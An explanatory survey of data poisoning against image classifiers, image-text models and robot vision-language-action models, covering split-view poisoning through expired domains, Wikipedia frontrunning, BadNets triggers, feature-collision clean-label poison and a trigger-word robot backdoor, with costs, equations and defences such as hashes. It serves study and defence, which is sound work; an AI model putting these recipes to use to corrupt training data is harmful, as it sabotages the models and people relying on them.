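# Data poisoning of vision and robot training data, and how seriously researchers take it

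## What data poisoning is and how vision and robot models learn

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through the examples it learns from. The attacker adds or alters some of those examples, and a model trained on the result then misbehaves in a way the attacker chose. The attacker may never have access to the model itself. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), similarly defines data poisoning in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning as an attack in which an adversary controls a subset of the training data by inserting or modifying examples.

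Data poisoning predates modern neural networks. NIST traces the first known attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for detecting network worms. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) attacked a then-standard classifier, which separates two classes by the widest gap it can find. They tested the attack on images of handwritten digits. Attacks on deep image networks followed, including BadNets in 2017, in which Gu and colleagues added a small patch to training images.

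### Training as error minimisation

Supervised training starts from pairs, each an input and the output it ought to produce. The model is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights, and training looks for weights that make the average error over the pairs small:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ is the desired output, and $f_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$. The loss $\ell$ measures how far the model's output is from $y_i$. Training goes through the examples in small batches and, after each batch, changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

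The formula doesn't record where an example came from, so an attacker's image counts as much as a legitimate one, and can count for more. An image classifier outputs a probability for each class, and the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the labelled class. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% but 4.6 when it is 1%, so an example whose label the model rates as unlikely has a disproportionate effect on the next correction. Large networks can also fit such outliers without getting worse on other examples. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, give this capacity to memorise outliers as one reason why poison can lie dormant in a deep network.

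An image-text model learns from images paired with text, so it doesn't need a fixed list of classes. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced one such model, CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs from public web sources. One network turns each image into a list of numbers, and a second does the same for each text. Training compares every image in a batch with every text, so a batch of $N$ pairs gives $N^2$ pairings, of which only $N$ are real. Training adjusts the weights so that real pairs get similar lists and the other $N^2-N$ pairings get dissimilar ones. CLIP's batches of 32,768 pairs give over a billion comparisons per step. To classify a picture afterwards, a user writes each class name into a caption ("a photo of a dog") and picks the caption that matches best. Captions serve as the labels in training, and whoever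 put a picture on the web probably wrote its caption.

Robots can learn by the same recipe. In behaviour cloning, the most widely used approach in robot learning according to *Learning Diverse Skills for Behavior Models with Mixture of Experts* (2026), a person steers the robot through a task by remote control while a computer records. One such recording is a demonstration, or episode. In the shared format that Cadene, Alibert and colleagues (2026), in *LeRobot*, describe, it holds the camera feeds, the sensor and motor readings and a written description of the task. Each moment of the recording then serves as a training pair, with the action the person took as the wanted output. Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *State Backdoor*, write the objective as

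$$\mathcal{L}_{BC}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(I,T,s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log p_\theta(a \mid I, T, s)\big]$$

where $I$ stands for the images, $T$ for the instruction, $s$ for the robot's joint positions, $a$ for the recorded action and $\mathcal{D}$ for the set of demonstrations. This is the classifier's loss again, with the human's action where the label stood.

Two things change for robots. First, a robot's output alters its next input, because moving the arm changes what the cameras show. A slightly wrong action can therefore carry the arm into positions that no demonstration covers. *Robotic Assistant* (2025) describes one remedy, DAgger, which goes back to the human expert repeatedly during training. Second, each episode supplies many training pairs. In *SmolVLA*, Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues (2025) trained their robot model on 481 datasets from volunteers, with 22,900 episodes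 and 10.6 million frames in total. That is about 460 frames per episode, so a single bad episode can put hundreds of bad pairs into the average.

SmolVLA is a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which takes camera images, a written instruction and the robot's joint positions as input and outputs actions. RT-2, an earlier VLA model, output its actions as text. SmolVLA instead learns to turn random noise into the recorded motion. Its loss uses a squared difference rather than a logarithm, but training still minimises the average loss over the demonstrations.

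Practitioners typically download a VLA model that a laboratory has already trained on a large, mixed dataset, then fine-tune it by continuing to train it on a smaller dataset from their own robot and task. Poisoned data can enter at either stage. Datasets for a single task are often tiny. Cadene and colleagues report good results from as few as 50 demonstrations with ACT, a popular small model, and one poisoned demonstration among 50 would be 2% of the data.

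### What does not count as poisoning

Tampering with inputs after training is a separate attack, called evasion. NIST cites black and white stickers that made a classifier misread road signs. A backdoor, the kind of poisoning triggered by a hidden signal, can also use a sticker, so the two attacks may look identical on the street. The difference is that an evasion sticker can fool a model trained on untampered data, because it exploits weaknesses that remain after normal training, while a backdoor sticker depends on an association the model learned from poisoned examples.

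Ordinary label errors are common, and they are not poisoning either. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that on average at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten widely used test sets. Human checkers confirmed 2,916 errors among the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard photo collection. Shukor and colleagues found similar problems in robot data, including task descriptions as bare as "Hold" or "Up" and some datasets with no instructions at all.

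The digit experiment of Biggio and colleagues suggests that a few bad examples from an attacker can do harm even though training data already contains this much accidental error. They trained a classifier to tell two digits apart from 100 images, plus one image with the wrong label. The error rate was 2–5%. They then adjusted the pixels of that one image step by step to increase the classifier's error as much as possible, keeping the same wrong label. The error rate rose to 15–20%. The number of wrong labels had not changed, so the damage came from the design of the image. Mistakes that follow a consistent pattern also matter, even when nobody designed them. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger networks reproduced the systematic label errors of a dataset more faithfully than smaller ones did.

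Finally, some downloaded model files can carry malware, which runs when the user loads the file and can steal passwords. This harm doesn't depend on anything the model learned. NIST lists malicious code from suppliers under "model poisoning", separately from data poisoning. A backdoor learned from data is stored in the same weights the model uses for its normal work, and it adds no code for a malware scanner to detect.

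### What the attacker wants

Some attackers want to make a model perform worse overall. Security researchers call this an availability or indiscriminate attack. The digit experiment is an example, since its one crafted image raised the error on test digits generally. In a hypothetical robot case, a contributor could upload demonstrations in which the gripper always closes a moment too early, so that an arm trained on them fumbles most of what it reaches for. Guo and colleagues sort the attacks on VLA models into manipulated inputs, jailbreaks (instructions that bypass a model's safety limits) and backdoors, but do not list general degradation. General degradation is also the easiest kind of poisoning to notice, because the model's ordinary accuracy falls.

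A targeted attack aims to cause an error on one chosen input, such as a particular photograph. *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), covers one such method, called feature collision. The attacker takes training images of another class and makes changes too small for a person to notice, so that the network's internal representation of them nearly matches that of the photograph. The images keep their correct labels. Training then leads the network to assign the region around those representations to the other class, so it misreads the photograph, which the attacker has not altered. In a robot version, again invented, an arm would restock every shelf in a shop properly except one, where it would knock the bottles over.

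A model with a backdoor works normally until a chosen signal, the trigger, is present. In BadNets, the trigger was a small patch. The attackers added it to some training images and changed their labels to a class of their choice, so the classifier learned to put any image with the patch into that class. In a robot experiment, Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, fine-tuned SmolVLA on 320 clean demonstrations of an arm placing a Lego brick on a square, plus three poisoned ones. In the poisoned episodes, the instruction began with the word "!Imperio" and every recorded action was the same fixed arm position. When the word appeared anywhere in the instruction, the arm locked into a fixed pose and completed none of 90 attempts. Without the word, it succeeded about half the time, as the unpoisoned model did.

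A backdoor requires more from the attacker than the other two aims do, because the attacker must influence both the training data and, later, the model's input when it is in use. Someone has to put the patch in front of the camera or the word into the instruction.

### What the attacker controls

An attacker who can only contribute data is in the weakest position. Biggio and colleagues observed in 2012 that an attacker usually cannot get into an existing training database but may well be able to supply new data to it. Some contributors also write the labels. If human annotators or automatic tools label all incoming data instead, the attacker needs clean-label poison, whose labels look correct to a human checker. According to NIST, clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples, but it is more realistic to assume that the attacker does not control the labels. The Lego experiment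 does not use clean-label poison. Each poisoned episode shows one still frame for the whole recording and has a nonsense word in its instruction, so anyone who played the file would notice.

An attacker who runs the training has much more control. Cinà and colleagues describe a customer who lacks computing power, sends the data to an outside firm and gets back a trained model. The customer can check the model's accuracy on examples kept out of training, but a model with a backdoor goes undetected if it passes that check. An attacker running the training can change the loss function, mix in any amount of poisoned data and keep training until normal performance recovers. Someone who has only the finished weights can still edit them directly or train them further before passing them on.

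A published attack is evidence of different risks depending on whether it assumes a data-only attacker, who can change some training data and nothing else, or a training-control attacker. An attack that works only when the attacker sets the loss function shows a risk in models downloaded from strangers. It is weak evidence about a laboratory that trains its own model on a public dataset with a few bad files in it, because the attacker there does not choose the model or the settings and never learns how much clean data will surround the poison. Guo and colleagues criticise earlier robot backdoors on these grounds, noting that BadVLA relied on a carefully optimised training process and TrojanRobot added a malicious component to the model.

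Their own attack needs only the dataset and a stand-in model on which to design the poison. But its trigger is a slightly unusual starting position of the robot's arm, which someone has to set. They suggest a maintenance technician, who would have legitimate access. That is possible, but a hostile technician could make the robot fail in simpler ways, so a data-only attack can be realistic in how it poisons the training data and still depend on an implausible way of triggering it.

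### How researchers score an attack

Suppose a recycling plant trains a camera on 10,000 photographs to sort glass from plastic. An attacker supplied 100 of them, which show glass bottles marked with a green dot but are labeled "plastic".

- The poisoning rate is the poisoned share of the training set: 100 in 10,000, or 1%.
- Clean performance is how well the model does its normal job. If it sorts 950 of 1,000 ordinary test photographs correctly, that is 95%.
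- The attack success rate is how often the attacker gets the intended result when the trigger is present. If the model calls 180 of 200 new glass bottles with a green dot "plastic", that is 90%.

These figures mean little without a comparison model trained only on the 9,900 unpoisoned photographs. If that model also called 60 of the dotted bottles plastic, the dot was confusing even without the poison, and less of the result is due to poisoning. In the Lego experiment, the trigger word alone cut the unpoisoned model's success rate from about 50% to 27.8%. Adding a single poisoned episode to the training data lowered it to 6.7%, and only this second drop is the effect of the poison. The comparison is especially important in robot studies because many, including Guo and colleagues', test attacks meant only to make the task fail. An arm that already fails half its attempts would score a 50%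 attack success rate without any backdoor.

The poisoning rate also doesn't show how many examples were poisoned. A hundred images are 1% of the plant's data but 0.000025% of CLIP's 400 million pairs, and they take the same effort to make. Researchers also disagree on what rate to assume. In its robot experiments, *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) tested its own attacks, as well as State Backdoor and BadVLA, at 20%, but tested two other published attacks at the 2% their inventors had specified. To reach 20%, an attacker has to supply a fifth of everything the robot learns from, which is plausible for somebody who controls the training but difficult for one contributor among many.

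## How corrupted data gets into image and robot datasets

An attacker first has to get poisoned data into a dataset, and most research on poisoning skips this step. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, point to hundreds of papers that assume the attacker can already change the training data. How hard this step is depends on who can write to the data between its source and the training run, and the difficulty is quite different for web images and robot recordings.

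A web photograph typically reaches a model in four stages. Someone puts it on a website, often with a short written description for people who can't see it. A crawler then archives the page. Dataset builders extract the picture's address and description from the archive, filter the results and publish what remains. Finally, a laboratory downloads the pictures and trains on them, perhaps years later. The non-profit LAION built its LAION-5B dataset this way. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) describes how LAION's researchers extracted 5.86 billion image-text pairs from pages that Common Crawl, a US non-profit, had archived.

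At the first stage, anyone with a website can supply both a picture and its caption. But they have to do it before the crawl, without knowing which pages the crawler will visit or which pairs will pass the filters. Nobody can look through five billion pictures, so the filters are automatic, and they miss some harmful material. LAION (2024) removed 2,236 links from the collection because they matched lists of suspected child sexual abuse images, which its filters should have caught before release. That material got in without anyone attacking the dataset. Carlini and colleagues investigated whether an attacker could be certain of getting material in.

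### Split-view poisoning

LAION-5B is a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures from the original websites. Maintainers publish lists instead of files because of copyright, privacy and storage costs (the pictures behind LAION-5B take up several hundred terabytes). The list stays the same after publication even if the websites change. Website owners rent their domain names, and when an owner stops paying the renewal fee, anyone can take over the name. The new owner can serve any picture at the old address, and everybody who downloads the dataset from then on gets that picture with the old caption.

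Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the later user see different things at the same address. The attacker doesn't have to guess which domains the dataset will include, because they can read the published list and buy domains that are on it. They can't change the captions or add entries, but they can search the list for captions that already suit them, such as ones that mention apples, and buy the domains behind those. In a simulated attack on LAION-400M, an earlier list of about 400 million pairs, this made a trained model misread most of the pictures the researchers had chosen.

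"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" measured how many images an attacker could control by buying expired domains in ten datasets: three collections of celebrity faces and seven sets of captioned images. The researchers looked up every domain from two data centres, in May and again in August 2022, and counted it as expired only if all four lookups failed. They kept the domains that a registrar offered for sale, left out those that speculators already owned, and ranked the rest by images per dollar. With $1,000, an attacker could have bought control of at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. A later table in the paper, which adds three datasets from 2023, gives a range of 0.01% to 0.61%. At July 2023 prices, control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, cost $60.

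The table below uses the later figures for six of the datasets. The picture counts are approximate because they are calculated from each dataset's size and percentage. All the percentages and download counts are lower bounds.

| Dataset | Released | Size (millions of images) | Share buyable for $1,000 | Pictures buyable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.01% | 232,000 | 7 |
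| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 0.10% | 747,000 | 5 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.05% | 204,000 | 10 |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 0.08% | 2,600 | 29 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 0.61% | 610 | 7 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 0.32% | 190 | 15 |

Attackers can poison a higher percentage of the images in older datasets, because more of those datasets' domains have expired. Expired domains accounted for 6.48% of PubFig's images but 0.29% of those in LAION-2B-en, which is newer. However, $1,000 spent on expired domains would give an attacker control of about a thousand times as many images in LAION-2B-en as in PubFig.

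Even a new dataset can contain links to expired domains, which an attacker can buy to control the images at those links. COYO-700M came out on 30 August 2022, while Carlini and colleagues were writing their paper. They checked it the same day and found that an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for under $1,000. The maintainers had taken nearly a year to collect the links, so some of the domains they collected early had lapsed before the release.

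The attack only affects people who download the pictures after the attacker has bought the domain. Carlini and colleagues therefore bought six domains from each dataset, three with the most images and three at random, and logged the requests, answering each with a "not found" error. To exclude search engines and other general crawlers, they counted a download only when one internet address asked for at least 90% of the dataset's pictures on their domains, and when those pictures made up at least half of its requests there. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They couldn't tell from the logs who these people were, or whether they trained a model that anyone else used. A separate search found no sign that a real attacker had done the same.

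### Frontrunning

Some datasets hold the content itself, in snapshots taken at set times. Wikipedia forbids crawlers on its live site and offers full copies instead. It starts copying the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. Anyone can edit an article, but other editors undo about half of all bad edits within five minutes, so a bad edit made at a random time will probably be gone before the next copy. But one made just before the copy stays in that snapshot permanently, even if an editor removes it from the live page a few minutes later. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning.

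It depends on good timing. Copying the English Wikipedia takes nearly a day, and the software goes through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so the timing of one snapshot is a good guide to the next. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict when it would reach an article to within about 30 minutes, with about another 30 minutes of uncertainty in the times they checked against. An attacker who edits too early gives editors time to undo the change, and one who edits too late misses the snapshot. The expected share of edits that get in is

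$$\mathcal{A}(a) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i \in D}\big(1 - p_i(a)\big)\big(1 - L_i(a)\big)$$

where $D$ is the set of articles and $a$ is how far the attacker shifts each edit from the predicted time. $p_i(a)$ is the probability that an editor undoes the edit before the copy, and $L_i(a)$ is 1 if the edit comes too late and 0 otherwise. Where the true time was uncertain, the researchers assumed whatever was worse for the attacker. The best choice of $a$ gave 0.065.

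About one malicious edit in fifteen would end up in the Wikipedia snapshot. Carlini and colleagues also express this as 6.5% of Wikipedia's articles, but an attacker would have to edit every article to poison that many, and the researchers expect bans and rate limits to prevent it. An attacker interested in a handful of articles could try each one several times and do better than one in fifteen. Estimates for the 35 other language editions they examined ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and 22 of those editions were easier to poison than the English one. The researchers estimated all of this from edit histories and made no edits of their own.

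Frontrunning is the lesser problem for vision models because Wikipedia snapshots are mostly used to train language models. Some image lists include many pictures from Wikipedia articles, but the 6.5% estimate is for article text.

### What the defences stop, and what they cost

The standard fix for split-view poisoning is for the maintainer to publish a cryptographic hash next to each address. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and changing the file in any way changes the fingerprint. Users can compute the hash of each file they download and discard any file that doesn't match.

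Websites often crop pictures, shrink them or save them in another format for innocent reasons, and any of these changes stops the hash from matching. Carlini and colleagues compared an original 2018 copy of Conceptual Captions 3M with a fresh download in 2023. Of 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched. A user who checks hashes would therefore throw away 1.8 million available pictures, probably almost all of them harmless, to keep out an attacker who could have bought a few thousand for $1,000. A perceptual hash, which is meant to stay the same when a picture changes slightly, would save many of them, and COYO-700M comes with such hashes. But attackers can design a poisoned picture whose perceptual hash matches the original's, so checking perceptual hashes doesn't reliably keep poisoned pictures out.

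A hash can detect only changes made to a picture after the hash was computed. LAION computed the hashes for LAION-5B in March 2023, from links that Common Crawl had collected up to September 2022. If someone had bought a domain and swapped its pictures between those dates, the swapped pictures would have valid hashes.

Frontrunning needs a different remedy, because the bad edit is in the official copy and its hash would be correct. Carlini and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia could copy articles in random order over 24 hours, so that an attacker would have to keep an edit in place all day to be sure it was copied. Bad edits last 2.5 hours on average, a figure raised by a minority that last much longer, and on that basis random order would protect about 89.5% of articles. They also suggest an alternative, in which Wikipedia would hold each snapshot back for a day and apply the corrections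 that trusted editors make in the meantime. Editors undo half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so about 10% would remain. Neither change would help much with articles that few people watch, or with edits that look correct to a human reader.

Reviewers at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted the paper but objected that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is absent, so it reveals no flaw in any established defence. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade had lacked such protection. They also compared the problem to SQL injection, an old way of breaking into databases that still does damage although a complete defence exists. Their claim about datasets is slightly exaggerated, since FaceScrub and PubFig did have hashes, but almost nobody used them. Only one of the six most popular download scripts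 for each dataset could check them. The reviewers' objection is a fair comment on how new the attack is, but it has little bearing on whether the attack would work.

Carlini and colleagues wrote to the maintainers of all ten datasets. Six datasets now come with hashes of the images: Conceptual Captions 3M and its larger successor, LAION-400M, and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added an option to check hashes to img2dataset, the tool behind about three quarters of the requests to their domains. The makers of LAION-400M left the hash check optional. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to the data lost by checking, and say that many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one. Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the frontrunning problem, though the paper doesn't mention any change to the Wikipedia snapshots.

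### Whether the weakness persists

LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023, after a Stanford researcher found links to abuse images in it, and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. The hashes meant to guard against poisoning helped with the cleaning, because LAION could compare them with child-protection organisations' lists of known images without opening any pictures. The new version has 5.5 billion pairs and is still a list of links. LAION says the hashes from 2023 keep unknown pictures out when users download the images, but this works only for users who compare the hashes. According to the documentation on *img2dataset*'s PyPI page, the tool computes a hash for every picture by default but compares it with the published one only if the user turns this on. The documentation recommends the comparison to anyone who wants to be "extra safe" and warns that it also rejects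 some good pictures.

People still use these lists. In June 2026, LAION's Hugging Face page for the English part of Re-LAION showed 4,269 downloads of the list in the previous month, though only some of those users will have gone on to fetch the pictures. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) built a new training set from Re-LAION-5B. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) drew 10,000 pairs from the English list to study image generators. It first tested that each address was well formed and that a server answered there, but a domain with a new owner would pass both tests.

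Smaller datasets such as Incidents1M, a collection of disaster photographs, also consist of labels and links. *Theia* (2026) downloaded 100,000 Incidents1M images from the web, using software that rejected partial downloads and error pages and tried another link when one was dead. These checks ensure that each file is complete, but they wouldn't catch a photograph that doesn't match its label.

Only some newer datasets include hashes. Three large web collections from 2023 came out without them, even though the attack was already public. CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion pairs from the same year, includes a SHA-256 hash for every image to guard against poisoning. DataComp, the project behind it, downloads the images with img2dataset, which can check them against the hashes.

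In mid-2026, split-view poisoning could still work against anyone who downloads images from such a list without checking their hashes. The prices and percentages from 2022 and 2023 may no longer hold, because more links have died and domains have changed hands since then. The effect on the newest commercial models is harder to judge. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) notes that Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen all disclosed training on parts of LAION-5B, but *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* observes that developers have since become cautious about disclosing their training data. A company that runs its own crawl and saves each picture at the same time as its caption isn't exposed to split-view poisoning, but it can still collect poisoned pictures that people post.

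### Who can write to robot data

Behaviour cloning needs joint positions and motor commands, which an ordinary web video of a robot doesn't include. Robot datasets therefore come mostly from people who operate robots and share the recordings as files, so buying an expired domain doesn't help an attacker. File hosts also make tampering after the upload easy to detect. In the Hugging Face discussion *File checksums*, jwkirchenbauer asked for a way to verify a large text dataset, and a staff member replied that users can already check each file against its SHA-256 hash. Hugging Face also hosts the LeRobot community's robot recordings. A matching hash shows that a file arrived as its owner uploaded it, but the owner may have poisoned it before uploading.

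These community uploads are the easiest way for corrupted data to enter a training set. Anyone with an account can share a dataset, and SmolVLA's training data came from such volunteers. Bühler and Schutera write that there is "no guarantee of contributor integrity". Uploads also seem to get little review before publication, since some datasets have missing or one-word instructions that a reviewer would presumably have sent back. Any review probably happens later, when a developer decides which datasets to train on.

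Bühler and Schutera estimate how much data an attacker would need to poison to attack the whole collection. A poisoning rate of about 1% was enough to disable their arm, and 1% of the collection's 22,900 episodes is about 230, or roughly five datasets of the average size of 48 episodes. The attacker wouldn't need a robot, because the method only alters existing recordings. Bühler and Schutera acknowledge that it is unknown whether 1% would still work at that scale.

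This costs even less than the $60 for LAION-400M. But the $60 attack is certain to reach people, because the addresses are already on a list that they are downloading. Someone attacking robot data has to publish poisoned datasets first and hope that a developer picks them, when there are only a few hundred others and the developer can look up the account that posted them. Carlini and colleagues bought real domains and observed real users requesting images from them, whereas Bühler and Schutera added the poisoned episodes to their own training data. Their experiment therefore shows what the poisoned episodes do once they are in the training data. It is plausible, but still an assumption, that an outsider could get them into a dataset that others train on.

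Attacks on the other sources of robot data assume that the attacker has more access. Open X-Embodiment, first released in 2023, combines dozens of existing datasets from robotics laboratories and contains over a million episodes. To poison it, an attacker would need to work at a contributing laboratory or break into its storage, which is much harder than opening an account. But people may be less inclined to inspect data that carries a laboratory's name, and unless the organisers check the episodes again, any corrupted data that a laboratory misses will end up in the combined dataset.

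Companies also pay people to steer robots and record demonstrations. A dishonest operator could choose the recorded actions and often the task description too, which is more control than the buyer of an expired domain has over image captions. The obvious check, whether the robot completed the task, would catch an arm that freezes but perhaps not one that completes the task in a slightly dangerous way. The risk depends on how a company supervises its staff, and outsiders can't see which checks it runs.

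A carmaker's vehicles record whatever they drive past, so an outsider who can't upload clips can still put a sticker on a road sign that the cars may record. The company decides which clips to keep and how to label them, so the attacker is limited to clean-label poison and can't know whether any of it was used. An employee or an outside labelling firm could poison the data far more easily.

With simulated data, the attacker would be someone who supplies the simulator, 3D objects or surface textures, rather than a bribed demonstrator. A developer who downloads such files from strangers trusts them much as a LeRobot user trusts an uploader. If another model generates the data, the poison could come from that model's training set. Bühler and Schutera cite research on language models in which poisoned content spread this way through synthetic training data, but they don't test this on robots.

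## How poisoned images change an image model

The effect of a poisoned image depends on which layers of the network are trained. An image classifier starts with a feature extractor, a long series of layers that turns the pixels into a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, called features, which describe what is in the picture. A final layer then divides the space of possible features into regions, one for each class. Developers with few pictures of their own often download a feature extractor, leave it unchanged and train only the final layer. Others train every layer, sometimes from random starting weights, which is called training from scratch. Some poisons that always work when only the final layer is trained have almost no effect when every layer is trained.

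### Mislabelled images with a trigger

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) added a trigger to copies of training images and changed the copies' labels, while keeping the originals in the dataset with their correct labels. The network therefore trained on the same stop sign twice, once without a sticker and labelled "stop", and once with a sticker and labelled "speed limit". The two images differ only in the sticker, so the network can't fit both labels unless its output depends on the sticker.

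They began with handwritten digits and used as the trigger one bright pixel in a corner that is dark in every ordinary image. They tried all 90 ways of making a network misread one digit as another. The poisoned networks classified at least 99.9% of the images with the trigger as the attacker's chosen digit, while their error on ordinary images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. In a variant where the trigger made the network misread every digit as the next one up, some of the pattern detectors in the network's first layer responded specifically to the trigger.

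The stop-sign experiment used 8,612 images of US road signs in three classes: stop signs, speed limits and warnings. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. With the trigger on the sign, the three poisoned networks classified 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of stop signs as speed limits. Their average accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for an unpoisoned network, so an overall accuracy test would have raised little suspicion. Testing each class separately might have raised more, because the network with the bomb trigger recognised only 76.3% of ordinary speed-limit signs, down from 88.3%.

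Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the sign as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. This shows that a trigger added to training images can also work as a physical object, but a single photograph can't show how often it works.

They then tested whether the backdoor would survive if a developer downloaded the US network and adapted it to Swedish road signs. The developer kept the feature extractor and retrained the last three layers on clean images of Swedish signs in five classes. The table gives the accuracy of the resulting networks.

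| Network adapted to Swedish signs | Ordinary signs | Signs with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Built on an unpoisoned US network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Built on a backdoored US network | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| The same, with trigger neurons strengthened 20 times | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| The same, with trigger neurons strengthened 100 times | 59.4% | 30.8% |

The Swedish network was less accurate on signs with the trigger, but it did not reliably give one wrong answer chosen by the attacker. Some neurons near the end of the US network's feature extractor had responded only to the trigger, and they still did in the Swedish network because the developer had not retrained them. The paper's headline 25% drop in accuracy comes from the version in which the attacker also multiplied the weights leading into those neurons by 20, which requires access to the model. With poisoned data alone, accuracy on signs with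 the trigger was about 9 points below the unpoisoned network's.

The paper assumes a training-control attacker throughout, and in some of the digit experiments the researchers had to adjust the training settings before the network would learn the poison. A data-only attacker could still contribute the mislabelled copies, but anyone who looks at a copy can see that the label is wrong, and the attack needs many copies. Marked images made up 10% of the training set in one successful digit attack. Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *The Eminence in Shadow*, give 7% as the lowest poisoning rate at which the BadNets patch succeeds more than 90% of the time.

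Feng and colleagues attribute the high rate to where the poisoned images lie in feature space. In the middle of a class, a relabelled image has many correctly labelled neighbours, which push the weights in the opposite direction. Few training images lie about equally far from the averages of two classes, so there is little to counteract a relabelled image there. They calculate that it shifts the weights about ten times as much as one in the middle of a class. Their own attack uses a faint trigger designed to move images into this sparse region, and they report more than 90% success at poisoning rates of 0.01% or less. An attacker needs a stand-in model to design this trigger, but not to add a yellow square.

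### Clean-label poison by feature collision

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, did without the wrong label and the trigger. Their attacker wants the model to misread one particular picture, the target $t$, such as a photograph of a fish. The attacker takes a picture $b$ from the class that the model should confuse it with, such as a dog, and looks for an altered picture $p$ that satisfies

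$$p = \arg\min_{x}\; \|f(x)-f(t)\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|x-b\|_2^2$$

Here $f(x)$ stands for the features that the extractor computes from picture $x$. The first term is small when the poison's features nearly match the target's. The second term penalizes visible changes, which keeps the poison looking like the original dog, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty. Both terms can be small at once because the extractor is imperfect, and many tiny pixel changes can add up to a large change in the features. A person who sees the result correctly labels it "dog".

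An example with two features, $u$ and $v$, shows what happens next. The training set has two dogs, at (0, 0) and (0, 2), and two fish, at (4, 0) and (6, 2). Suppose the final layer separates the classes with the straight line that leaves the widest gap between them, which is the vertical line $u = 2$. The target is a fish that isn't in the training set, with features (3.2, 3). It is to the right of the line, so the model correctly classifies it as a fish.

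The attacker now takes a dog photograph at (0, 1) and changes its pixels until its features are (3, 3). The squared distance to the target falls from 14.24 to 0.04. When this photograph enters the training set with the label "dog", the old line is wrong, because it puts a dog among the fish. The widest-gap line that fits all five training pictures is

$$u - v = 2$$

which is tilted 45 degrees from the old one. For the target, $u - v$ is 0.2, so it is now on the dogs' side. For the two training fish $u - v$ is 4, so the model still gets them right. The attacker never touched the target. It changed sides because it was next to the poison.

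The attacker has to know the feature extractor for this to work. With a different extractor, the altered dog might still have features near (0, 1), among the other dogs. The line $u = 2$ would then classify it correctly, so training would leave the line in place and the target would still be classified as a fish.

In the main experiment, the attacker knew the extractor. Shafahi and colleagues used a public network called InceptionV3 and retrained only its final layer to tell dogs from fish, with 900 training images of each. In each of 1,099 trials, they added one poisoned image, trained the layer and checked a different target image. The model misread the target every time, typically with over 99% confidence. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average, from 99.5%, and the model's boundary between dogs and fish turned by an average of 23 degrees.

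The perfect score is partly due to the set-up. The final layer had 2,048 features and only 1,801 training images, so there were always weights that fitted every image, including the poison. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that 100% isn't generally achievable. With more images than adjustable weights, the final layer might not be able to fit them all, and the poison could well be one it misclassifies.

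The attack mostly fails when training can change every layer. A second experiment, on a smaller network, used a single poisoned frog image to try to make the model classify an aeroplane as a frog. Training on the poison repaired the flaw in the feature extractor that the attack relied on. The early layers changed so that the poison's features moved back among those of the other frogs, while the boundary and the aeroplane's features stayed where they were. In the two-dimensional example, this would be like moving the poison from (3, 3) back to (0, 1) without moving the line.

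Shafahi and colleagues got around this by using about 50 poisoned images, each with a faint overlay of the target at up to 30% opacity. The network could no longer easily separate the target from so many different pictures that partly contained it, so it misclassified a bird as a dog about 60% of the time. The target's features shifted into the other class, while the boundary between the classes hardly moved. Even in this attack, the network started from weights that had already learned the task rather than training from scratch.

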